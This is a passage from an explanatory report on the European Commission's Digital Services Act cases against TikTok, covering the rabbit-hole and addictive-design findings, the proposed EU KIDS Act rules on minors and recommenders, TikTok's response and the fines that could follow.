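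Minors would also get tools to adjust and reset their recommendations, and at least one option without profiling, according to Mondaq's *EU Kids Act*. The proposal would bar children under 15 from opening their own accounts on services that pose a risk to them, and it counts recommenders based on profiling as a risk. On an app like TikTok, the new rules would therefore mainly affect people aged 15 to 17, and any 13- and 14-year-olds using the limited accounts that guardians could set up for them. The rules would not help the vulnerable adults whom the November finding also mentions.

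Part of this is already in the EU's 2025 guidelines, which say that platforms should put explicit signals first and use implicit ones only when this is in the child's best interests, as 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains. Unlike the guidelines, the KIDS Act would be binding, and it would also require the Commission to act much faster. Legal 500's *EU Kids Act* (2026) reports that the Commission would have 30 working days to adopt preliminary findings and 90 to reach a final decision. The rabbit-hole finding came 991 days after the Commission opened its TikTok investigation, and officials said they had spent two and a half years building their investigative tools. They may be able to reuse the tools, but a case against a less familiar recommender would be difficult to prepare in 30 working days.

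The European Parliament and member states' governments still have to agree on the text. A parliamentary committee had earlier called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors (Society for Computers & Law, *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures*), so members may try to make the rule stricter. If the law is adopted, it is unlikely to apply before 2028, according to Legal 500.

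### TikTok's reply and the state of the case

TikTok rejected the November findings. In a statement to Reuters, which Cybernews reprinted, a spokesperson called them "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that they distort how the platform is built. The company says it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see, which contradicts the Commission. TikTok could settle this point by showing how many similar videos users receive in the weeks after they press "Not interested" or refresh the feed. Its public statement contained no such figures, but TikTok may give them to the Commission in its formal response.

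The company had already disputed a different set of findings in February. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, all of which can keep people using the app. Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026) reports that the Commission thought TikTok's screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding breaks at night and adapting the recommender.

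The February case is therefore mainly about how long and how compulsively people watch, and the November case is about what their feeds contain. The first problem can affect someone who watches cheerful football clips until three in the morning, and the second someone who watches for half an hour a day but sees almost only videos about losing weight. The problems are connected because a recommender that learns from viewing time may narrow the feed if that keeps people watching for longer.

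Another finding, in July, concerned minors' accounts. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that if 16- and 17-year-olds make their accounts public, the For You feed can recommend their videos to any other user. This danger is closer to the one in the case of YouTube's family videos.

Officials also said that TikTok's recent settlement with the US state of Alabama "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as the November case. They have an interest in presenting their own case as more ambitious. Unlike the settlement, the Commission's demands do not yet bind TikTok.

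The February and November findings were both preliminary when the Commission issued them. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* notes that the November findings do not prejudge the outcome of the investigation. TikTok can reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. In February, Isola said that this stage had taken a year or more in earlier cases (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

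If the Commission confirms a breach, it can impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum depends on whose turnover counts. Solarova puts TikTok's 2024 turnover at roughly €21 billion, which would allow a fine of about €1.3 billion. Stokel-Walker applies the limit to the parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025, and that would allow a fine of about $11 billion. The For You feed in Europe can keep using viewing time until the Commission makes a final decision or TikTok offers changes.
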